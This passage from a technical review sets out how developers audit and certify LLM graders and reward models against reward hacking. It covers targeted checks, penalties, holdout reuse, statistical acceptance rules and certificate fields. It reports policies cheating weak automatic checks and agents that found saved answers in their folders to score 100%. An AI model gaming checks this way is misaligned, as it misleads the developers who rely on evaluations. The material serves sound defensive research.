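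With a budget of a third of all passing outputs, the rule nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking random groups with the same budget left cheating at 36% to 52% of outputs in the last ten steps. Random checking also used about twice as many checks, because more cheating outputs kept passing. A budget of 20% was enough in both runs where it was used, but 10% failed in both. On a second task, arithmetic puzzles, a budget of 28% worked.

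The penalty for a caught cheat mattered as much as the choice of groups. If a developer gives a caught cheat only the ordinary failure reward, every output in a group whose only passes were cheats gets the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from that group. Cheats in unchecked groups still earn the pass reward. Li and colleagues instead set the reward for a caught cheat as far below the failure reward as the pass reward is above it. A pass received 3.5, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a caught cheat −2.5. When they checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, the rate of cheating late in training was 0.04% with this penalty and 46% with the ordinary failure reward.

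A developer can also test its plan for the checks before training. Li and colleagues ran the expensive check on the starting policy's outputs for about 1,000 prompts, then calculated whether cheating would have a positive or negative total advantage under the planned checks and penalties. The sign correctly predicted whether cheating would persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 whose predictions they had registered in advance.

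Moya and colleagues use audited errors differently, by changing the training update directly. Let $p_H$ be the probability that the policy produces an accepted error, $g$ the direction in which ordinary training moves the policy, and $P$ an operation that removes the part of a change that lies along $g$. Their correction, with strength $\lambda$, lowers the probability of accepted errors if

$$\lambda\,\lVert P\nabla p_H\rVert^2 > \nabla p_H \cdot g.$$

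The left side is how fast the correction reduces accepted errors, and the right side is how fast ordinary training increases them. Because of $P$, the correction leaves the growth of the overall acceptance rate unchanged, so any fall in accepted errors means a matching rise in correct outputs. The proof assumes that the audits cover all the errors the policy makes and that the grader never rejects a correct output.

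In the language-model experiment, a small model had to replace digits in a sequence, but the automatic check covered only the last two. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, accuracy reached 97.2% when every accepted output was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were. Random audits probably sufficed because the prompts encouraged a single error, copying a wrong hint, so the audited errors resembled the rest. A policy with many kinds of error would need wider audit coverage.

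Both studies used programs for both the weak check and the expensive one, so neither shows how well these methods work with an LLM grader and human labels. In one run on the arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues used about 1,500 checks in 40 steps, which is easy for a program but a lot of work for experts. If some wrong outputs also fool the labellers, the policy will still earn rewards for them.

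Checks chosen to improve training also can't measure the grader's error rate, because they find cheats more often than random checks do. In the first five steps on the programming task, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% of the checks on random groups. An auditor therefore needs a separate random sample at each checkpoint.

### Which outputs people should label

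Random samples are necessary for measuring error rates, but labels for other purposes can go where they are most informative. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) estimates which of a pairwise grader's choices a human would agree with. A reward model represents the difference between the two answers as a list of numbers, and a small network learns from a few human labels to predict agreement. The method then adjusts each prediction using similar comparisons whose labels it treats as reliable. It sends comparisons with uncertain predictions to people, adds their labels and repeats the process.

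With GPT-5.4 as the grader on coding questions, the method raised agreement with human preferences from 63.9% to 67.2% using about 101 labels. Four standard methods reduced agreement, even with 590 labels each. These results don't isolate the effect of choosing which comparisons to label, because the methods also learn differently. A separate test with Gemini 2.5 Flash did isolate it. Agreement rose by 3.33 points when the method chose the comparisons and by 2.80 points when it picked them at random, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method. When the researchers left the network untrained, random selection did better (2.59 points against 1.17), so uncertainty is a useful guide only if it is estimated well.

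Choosing which outputs to label biases the estimated error rate unless the auditor corrects for how they were chosen. Suppose a grader has accepted 1,000 outputs, 200 of them with low confidence. If 40% of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 are wrong, the true total is 120 wrong outputs, or 12%. An auditor labels 100 of the low-confidence outputs and 40 of the others, and finds 40 + 2 wrong ones, or 30% of the labelled sample. The auditor can correct this by weighting each label by the inverse of its output's chance of selection, which gives weights of 2 for the low-confidence outputs and 20 for the others. The estimate is then 40 × 2 + 2 × 20, which equals the true total of 120. This requires the auditor to record the selection chances and to give every output some chance of selection. Li and colleagues' rule fails the second requirement because it never checks most of the groups with many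 passes.

### How reuse wears out an audit set

An audit set gives a fair estimate of a grader's errors only if nobody has used it to choose the grader. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of the grader's prompt on 200 labelled outputs, and every version is really 80% accurate. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.8 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best measured accuracy will be about 85% on average, and the developer will see a false improvement. In practice, versions give many of the same verdicts, so the effect is usually smaller. But it accumulates when the developer bases each new version on the results of earlier ones, because each decision partly fits the grader to chance features of those 200 outputs.

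In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which limits how much each test reveals. The developer works on one labelled set while the auditor keeps another hidden. When the developer tests a version, the auditor compares its scores on the two sets. If the scores nearly agree, the auditor reports only the working-set score, which the developer already knows. Otherwise, the auditor reports the hidden score with random noise added. In a related method, the Ladder, the auditor reports a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best.

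Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, give a bound on how misleading a reused set can be. They wrote it for agents that receive rewards for learning, but the proof covers any average loss on a fixed distribution, such as a grader's share of wrong verdicts. Let $L$ be the true loss and $\hat L$ the loss on the audit set, and suppose that they differ by at most $\Delta$ for every version the developer could reach. Then

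$$\hat L_{\text{start}} - \hat L_{\text{end}} \le L_{\text{start}} - L_{\text{end}} + 2\Delta.$$

The gains and losses of the intermediate versions cancel, so only the errors in measuring the first and last versions remain. The number of tests still matters because it affects $\Delta$. For $N$ possible versions, $n$ labelled outputs and a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

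$$\Delta \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This formula shows how much each kind of report can inflate the apparent improvement. With 2,000 labelled outputs and 95% confidence, the apparent improvement is at most 7 points too large if the developer chose both versions in advance, so that $N$ is 2. If the developer received 20 pass-or-fail results and used them to decide what to try next, there are about a million possible final versions, and the limit is 13 points. With 20 exact scores, each of which could take 2,001 values, the limit is 39 points. These are worst cases, but they show why an auditor should report as little as possible.

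Mittal and Gupta also simulated an attacker that saw only the scores on a set of 200 items and could request 8,000 scores. The apparent improvement exceeded the true one by 3.24 units of loss, about twice their calculated allowance of 1.64, in all 20 runs. The attacker must therefore have reached versions that their calculation of $\Delta$ did not cover. Scoring each request on a new random subset of the items reduced the excess to 1.37. Using the Ladder, rounding the scores, and reporting only a single result at the end each reduced it to zero.

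A sealed set of old outputs would still be useless after training, because the bound assumes the output distribution stays fixed. The auditor should instead seal the prompts, along with any reference answers or hidden tests, and have the final policy write new outputs for them.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one LLM repeatedly rewrote another's grading instructions. The grader rated directories of code on a five-point scale. It matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the tuning directories with the same verdicts, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%.

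The difference could have causes other than overfitting. With 12 matches out of 15, the 95% interval runs from 55% to 93%, even without accounting for tuning. The labels also came from different sources. Engineers scored the 15 directories, while another LLM, tuned to match the engineers, scored the remaining 39. Whatever the causes, reporting the tuning result would have greatly overstated the grader's agreement.

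Wahi's system now sets aside a fixed group of test cases and releases only their overall pass rate. In the largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi treats this as evidence of real improvement, but the held-out gain is only two cases.

Sealing also has to physically block access to the answers. In early runs of the same system, agents found saved answers in their working folders and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without access to the files. They were caught because they passed a faulty case that no honest analysis could pass. Wahi now deliberately includes such cases, and an auditor could add a few to a sealed set.

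### A schedule for the checks

The schedule below combines these methods. The final sample needs to contain enough wrong outputs to support the claim, at least 59 for a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Stage | What to do | What the result is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Seal a random set of prompts with their reference answers or hidden tests | The final audit only |
| Before training | Measure each grader's AUC on labelled outputs from the starting policy | Dropping weak graders |
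| Before training | Sample about 4,000 outputs, mainly to hard prompts, and calculate the exposure of each error type | Choosing which loopholes to repair first |
| During training | Label a random sample of new outputs at fixed checkpoints | Tracking the false-positive rate and deciding when to stop |
| During training | Check the groups with the fewest accepted outputs, and penalise caught errors | Correcting the policy |
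| During training | Recalculate exposure after every repair | Finding the next loophole |
| At the end | Freeze the grader and policy, generate new outputs for the sealed prompts, and have people label them without seeing the verdicts | Deciding on the certificate |

If the developer changes the grader after seeing the final result on the sealed set, certifying the new version requires a new sealed set.

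## Deciding whether to certify the grader and what to write in the certificate

Once the measurements are complete, the auditor has to decide what claims they justify. Published work offers several standards for approving a grader, and these standards support very different claims.

### Agreement with experts

The most familiar standard is percentage agreement with human labels. *APE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which LLM agents edit a library of formal proofs, checked its graders against expert ratings of 64 solutions. The graders agreed with the experts 89% to 94% of the time, which the paper presents as evidence of reliability. With 64 solutions, an accuracy of 94% has a 95% interval from about 85% to 98%. The false-positive rate is even less certain. If half the solutions were wrong and a grader rejected all 32 of them, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 9%.

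An overall percentage can also hide large differences between data sources. *ProofPatch* (2026) tested a grader that flags statements in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, when they don't match the informal mathematics they should express. The grader was right on 84.5% of 1,487 statements. In one source, 90.5% of the statements it flagged were unfaithful, but among graduate-level statements only 40 of the 78 it flagged were. The published figures imply that it missed about 13% of unfaithful statements and wrongly flagged about 20% of faithful ones. A developer who required 80% agreement would approve this grader, although nearly half of the graduate-level statements it flagged were faithful.

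For some tasks the only available standard is a preference. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) counted a grader as aligned with reviewers if it scored the version of a proof they accepted above the version they had sent back. Six grader models did this for 63.5% to 80.8% of 218 pairs. These results help in choosing between the six, but they don't show that any of them would reject a bad proof, because a grader could give both versions high scores.

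### Properties that a program can test

Collecting new human ratings for every model, prompt and threshold is expensive. Hersch, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Judge*, therefore propose four automatic tests for graders that compare Lean theorems and specifications with a reference version:

- **Identity:** a copy of the reference should get a top score.
- **Bug monotonicity:** inserting bugs should not raise the score.
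- **Specification monotonicity:** removing parts of the specification should not raise the score.
- **Stability:** repeated runs and reworded prompts should give similar scores.

Across eight graders, a trust index combining the results had a rank correlation with human agreement of between 0.74 and 0.91, depending on which set of human labels was used. Of the individual tests, the one that removes specifications best predicted human agreement, followed by the one that inserts bugs.

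The sample had only eight graders, and some were deliberately poor, such as a random scorer and a measure of how many edits separate two texts. If two were such controls, an index that ranked both last and ordered the other six at random would still have an average correlation of 0.58.

Hersch and colleagues do not claim that their tests guarantee performance in deployment, and *CertJudge*, a companion paper, includes the same caveat. Failing a test is more informative than passing one. A grader that gives a higher score after someone inserts a bug is definitely faulty, but one that catches planted bugs may still accept the more plausible errors that a policy learns during training. Because the tests need no new labels, they are best suited to comparing graders and checking whether a certified grader has changed.

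### Letting the grader decide only the clear cases

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, ask how much of the work a grader can take over before it makes too many mistakes. Their graders read a trajectory, the record of an AI agent's actions, and score from 0 to 1 how likely it is that the agent completed its task. The system rejects trajectories at or below a lower threshold $\theta_{\text{rej}}$, releases those at or above an upper threshold $\theta_{\text{rel}}$, and sends the rest to a person. With $Y$ = 1 for a real success and $S$ for the score, the two error rates are

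$$P(Y=1 \mid S \le \theta_{\text{rej}}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y=0 \mid S \ge \theta_{\text{rel}}).$$

A certificate for rejection with a 10% budget means, with 95% confidence, that at most 10% of the automatically rejected trajectories were successes.

Both error rates depend on the share of outputs that are correct, so neither is the false-positive rate. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones. If 90% of the outputs are correct, 6% of the accepted outputs are wrong, which is within a 10% limit for release. If 40% are correct, 45% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

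#### Why resampling must be by task

Developers often run many agents on the same tasks, and attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. In one of Gan and colleagues' test sets, 512 trajectories covered only 32 simple web tasks, and the correlation between outcomes on the same task was 0.80. A standard certificate that treats trajectories as independent allowed the grader to decide 98% of them with a 20% error budget. Gan and colleagues then drew new samples of 32 tasks with replacement, keeping all the trajectories for each task drawn. The error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of these samples, but the certificate allows this in only 5%.

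Their own method, TaskBoot, uses the same resampling to choose a threshold:

1. Fix 40 candidate thresholds in advance, as quantiles of the scores.
2. Draw a new sample of tasks with replacement and calculate the error rate among the cases each threshold would decide.
3. Repeat this many times, and certify a threshold if the 99.875th percentile of its error rates is within the budget.
4. Among the certified thresholds, use the one that decides the most cases.

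The percentile is so high because the method divides the 5% risk of error by 40, to allow for trying 40 thresholds.

The guarantee is asymptotic, so the theory ensures it only as the number of tasks grows. Resampling uses the observed tasks to imitate fresh draws from the population, and a handful of tasks may represent that population badly. In simulations with as few as 20 tasks, the true error rate exceeded the budget in at most 1% of trials. Gan and colleagues also tried methods with exact guarantees, but these certified nothing on any of the real test sets. The case against the standard certificate is also weaker than the 17.5% figure suggests, because that certificate stayed within its allowed risk in all their simulations and clearly failed on only one real test set.

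TaskBoot has a further weakness when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors below a threshold, neither does any resample, so the estimated upper limit is zero no matter how few tasks there are. An auditor who uses the method should also require a minimum number of independent cases.

#### What the method certified

The table shows how much of each test set a trained grader with 4 billion parameters could reject automatically with a 10% error budget.

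| Test set | Tasks | Certified share | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple web tasks, weaker agents | 32 | 84% | The untrained grader already reached 83% |
| Simple web tasks, frontier agents | 32 | 76% | The untrained grader already reached 71% |
| Live websites | 68 | 59% | The untrained grader reached 51% |
| Tool-use dialogues | 84 | 30% | The untrained grader reached 0% |
| Code repair | 382 | 0% | Hidden tests decide the outcome |
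| Terminal sessions | 13 | 37% | Too few tasks to rely on |
| Code repair in several languages | 7 | 62% | Too few tasks to rely on |

Gan and colleagues chose thresholds on one set of tasks and checked them on others. In the first four test sets, at most 3.7% of the automatic rejections were mistakes. The last row shows why they disregard results from fewer than 20 tasks. The 62% is 13 trajectories, and even if all 13 were independent and correctly rejected, the exact upper limit on the error rate would be 21%.

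The larger code-repair set had the most tasks, but nothing could be certified there because success depended on hidden tests whose results never appeared in the trajectory. More labels can't make up for information the grader doesn't have. A stronger model doesn't always help either. GPT-5.6 Sol qualified to reject 70% of the live-website trajectories but none of the tool-use dialogues. Recalibrating its scores would not change this, because TaskBoot depends only on how the scores rank the trajectories.

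On the release side, the method certified nothing on any test set with a 10% budget. With a 20% budget, it certified 27% of the tool-use dialogues and nothing else. These certificates therefore let a developer discard failures automatically, but not accept successes. A policy trained against a grader exploits the grader's wrong acceptances, and the agents that Gan and colleagues tested had not been trained against the grader.

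They also used automatically rejected trajectories as training labels for the grader. In six such rounds, at most 4.1% of the labels were wrong. A second round on the live-website data had only 2.4% wrong labels, but it reduced the certified share from 58.5% to 46.5%. Gan and colleagues attribute the drop to selection bias, because the added examples were all clear failures. A grader's decisions can therefore be poor training data even when few of them are wrong.

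### What each standard supports

Afrin and Shihab's test, described earlier, can show that a recalibrated score fails in a new domain, but a score that passes may still be badly calibrated. Lamparth and colleagues' standard requires measuring true quality and several features on optimised outputs, which is enough to judge a bias correction.

| Standard | What it can support | What it leaves open |
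|---|---|---|
| Agreement threshold | One grader matches the labels better than another on these outputs | How often the grader accepts wrong outputs |
| Automatic properties | The grader has a definite fault, or has changed | Errors unlike the planted ones |
| Selective automation | Few of the grader's automatic decisions are wrong on similar tasks and agents | The error rate after agents train against the grader |
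| One-sided rejection test | The recalibrated score is unfit for the new domain | Whether a score that survives is fit |
| Quality and feature drift on optimised outputs | A correction improved answers without moving the other listed features | Other features, and the false-positive rate |

None of these standards limits the false-positive rate on optimised outputs, so a certificate for an accept-or-reject grader must also report that rate.

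### Matching the standard to the use

A fixed audit set is enough when a developer only wants to measure outputs that nobody has optimised against the grader, provided that new labels confirm the old error rates. The developer should check that the outputs are unoptimised, because a team that tries 20 system prompts and keeps the one with the best score has optimised against the grader, even though it trained nothing.

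Certifying a grader for best-of-N selection requires evidence about the selected outputs. When N is small, the auditor can reweight labelled outputs from the reference policy to get this evidence, if there are several per prompt. At N = 4, the formula given earlier puts the effective share at 7/16, or about 44% of the labels. At N = 64 the share is only 3%, and labelling the selected outputs directly is more sensible.

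Before certifying the grader, the auditor has to label outputs from the policy produced by reinforcement learning, and the result covers that policy only. A new run with the same settings can turn out differently, as Zhou's five Gemma runs did. If three pilot runs all pass, the chance that the next one fails could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 runs that all pass. Pilot runs can therefore help a developer decide whether to start a large run, but they aren't enough to certify the grader for it.

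### An acceptance rule

The simplest rule is to certify a false-positive rate below 5% if the grader rejects all of 59 wrong outputs drawn independently at random from those the optimised policy produces. If the true rate were 5% or higher, the chance of this would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 outputs it would be 5.1%, so 59 is the smallest number that keeps the chance below 5%.

If the grader accepts one of the 59 wrong outputs, the upper limit rises to 7.8% and the auditor has to refuse the certificate. An auditor who wants to allow for one acceptance needs to plan for 93 wrong outputs from the start. The larger test also gives good graders a better chance of passing, as the table shows for a grader whose true false-positive rate is 1%.

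| Acceptances allowed | Wrong outputs needed | Chance that this grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

An auditor cannot start with a sample of 59 and extend it to 93 after one acceptance, because that gives a bad grader two chances to pass. A grader with a true acceptance rate of 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time. An auditor who wants the option of a second look can require 72 rejections out of 72 at the first look and at most one acceptance in 110 at the second, which keeps the total risk of passing such a grader within 5%.

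Choosing the grader's threshold on the same labels also weakens the evidence. If the auditor tries 40 thresholds and divides the 5% risk among them, the minimum number of labels rises from 59 to 131. Fixing the threshold on other data first avoids this increase.

#### Several outputs from one prompt

Wrong outputs for the same prompt often contain the same mistake, so the grader tends to accept or reject them together. If there are $m$ wrong outputs per prompt and the grader's verdicts on them have correlation $\rho$, the required number grows by the design effect,

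$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With eight wrong outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, and the auditor needs about 266 wrong outputs instead of 59. If an auditor collects 59 wrong outputs from only eight prompts and the correlation is 0.8, they provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Even if the grader accepts none of them, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be about 27%.

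These calculations need a value for $\rho$, but a sample with no acceptances gives no information about it. The safest approach is to have the policy write one output for each prompt and continue until 59 different prompts have produced a wrong output. Prompts can also be related, so 50 versions of one maths problem with different numbers should not count as 50 prompts.

A grader that rejects everything would satisfy this rule, so the certificate also needs a minimum true-positive rate. If the grader accepts 80 of 100 independent correct outputs, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 72%.

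### The certificate, filled in for a length penalty

The table fills in the fields of a certificate for Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment. The grader is a trained reward model with a correction, and the claim is that the correction improved it. The tolerances are illustrative.

| Field | What to write | Length-penalty experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The exact statement to certify | Training on the corrected score gives better answers than training on the original, with no drift in other biases |
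| Grader | Model version, prompt, threshold and runs per output | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus 8 points per 100 tokens; no accept-or-reject threshold |
| Reference policies | At least two, of different lineage | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct only |
| Optimisation pressure | N, or the training method, steps, KL penalty and final divergence | GRPO for 600 steps with $\beta$ = 0.02, four runs with the penalty and four without |
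| Prompts | Source and subject | UltraFeedback for training; separate question sets for testing |
| Feature panel | Every feature measured | Length, stated confidence, sycophancy |
| Tolerances | Limits fixed before the test | Accuracy may fall by at most 2 points and average confidence may move by at most 0.02 |
| Truth source | Who or what decides correctness | Reference answers to open trivia questions (TriviaQA) |
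| Confidence level | Level for each claim | 95% |
| Result | Change in quality, drift and error rates | Accuracy 56% → 41%; confidence 0.80 → 0.84; length 204 → 170 tokens |
| Expiry and triggers | Date and events that end the certificate | None, because there is no certificate |
| Decision | Certified or refused | Refused |

The 15-point fall in accuracy is enough for refusal. Average confidence also changed by twice its tolerance. Relaxing that tolerance to 0.05 would let confidence pass, but the correction would still fail on accuracy. Confidence also became less informative, which its average does not show. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

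An auditor who used only multiple-choice questions as the truth source would have missed the damage, because accuracy on them did not change. Sycophancy showed no statistically significant change, but that would not establish "no drift" without an equivalence test. Even if the results had been good, the certificate would have needed a second reference policy. In the runs without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the refusal to certify applies to the corrected score and not to the original reward model.

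### When to test again

A certificate covers a particular grader, set of policies and amount of optimisation. It should lapse when any of the following happens:

- The developer changes the grader's model, prompt, threshold or number of runs per output.
- The grader starts to score a policy of a new lineage, or one optimised further than the certificate allows.
- The prompts come from a new domain, or the labellers adopt a new standard.
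- A feature on the panel drifts beyond its tolerance, or the acceptance rate rises clearly above the certified true-positive rate.
- Someone finds an exploit that the panel does not cover.

An expiry date protects against changes that nobody notices, such as a provider updating a hosted model. The date should be earlier where policies change quickly. Between full audits, the developer can run automatic tests like those of Hersch and colleagues every day and order a new audit if the results shift.

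The auditor should record every certification attempt, including failures. A grader with a true false-positive rate of 5% has about a one in 20 chance of passing the 59-output test. A developer who can keep requesting new tests for that grader and report only the best result has a 39% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts.

### Objections to this standard

An audit takes more labelling time as policies improve, because wrong outputs become rarer. Suppose an auditor needs 59 wrong outputs from each of two policies. If 40% of outputs are wrong, this takes about 295 labels, or 30 hours at six minutes per label. If only 5% are wrong, it takes about 236 hours. Using the same six-minute figure, Gan and colleagues estimate that their certificate saves about 30 hours of review per thousand tool-use trajectories. At that rate, the 30-hour audit would save as much time as it takes after roughly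 a thousand trajectories. The auditor can find wrong outputs faster by using harder prompts, but the certificate then covers only those prompts. For low-stakes uses, it may be better to skip the certificate and claim only what a fixed audit shows.

**Unmeasured features.** A panel tests only the features in it. The false-positive rate partly fills this gap because it counts wrong outputs that the grader accepts, whether or not anyone has named the feature responsible. The panel is still needed for harms that don't make an answer wrong, such as flattery or unjustified confidence in a correct answer. Both checks can miss rare exploits. If one kind of accepted error makes up 2% of the wrong outputs, a sample of 59 wrong outputs has a 30% chance of containing none.

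Labelling mistakes can make the rule too strict or too lenient. Suppose 3% of the outputs marked wrong are really correct, and the grader accepts 90% of correct outputs. Even a grader that never accepts a wrong output would then pass the 59-output test only 20% of the time. A second expert should check any output that seems to cause a failure. Checking only those outputs would favour the grader, so the auditor should also include some outputs the grader rejected, without telling the expert which ones it accepted.

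The more dangerous mistake is to mark a convincing wrong output as correct, because it then drops out of the sample. If labellers miss a share $s$ of the wrong outputs that the grader accepts, but none of those it rejects, the measured false-positive rate is

$$\frac{f(1-s)}{1-fs},$$

where $f$ is the true rate. With $s$ = 0.5, a true rate of 5% appears as 2.6%, so the auditor needs 116 rejections out of 116 instead of 59 out of 59. Test outputs with known answers can give an estimate of $s$. Where experts hold different standards, the certificate has to say whose it uses.

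**No published method has met the standard.** None of the 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey reported enough to certify a bias correction, mostly because they left out measurements rather than because corrections failed tests. The twelve that showed better quality after optimisation could have measured feature drift on the same outputs. Testing against the standard is therefore practical, but this doesn't show how many corrections would pass.

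One published grader comes close to qualifying for a certificate that covers only the false-positive rate. When Zhou's grader solved each maths problem without seeing the policy's answer, it rejected every wrong answer, on average more than 120 per trained policy, which is about twice what the acceptance rule requires. A full certificate would still need a second policy lineage and a feature panel, and would cover only problems with answers that a program can compare.
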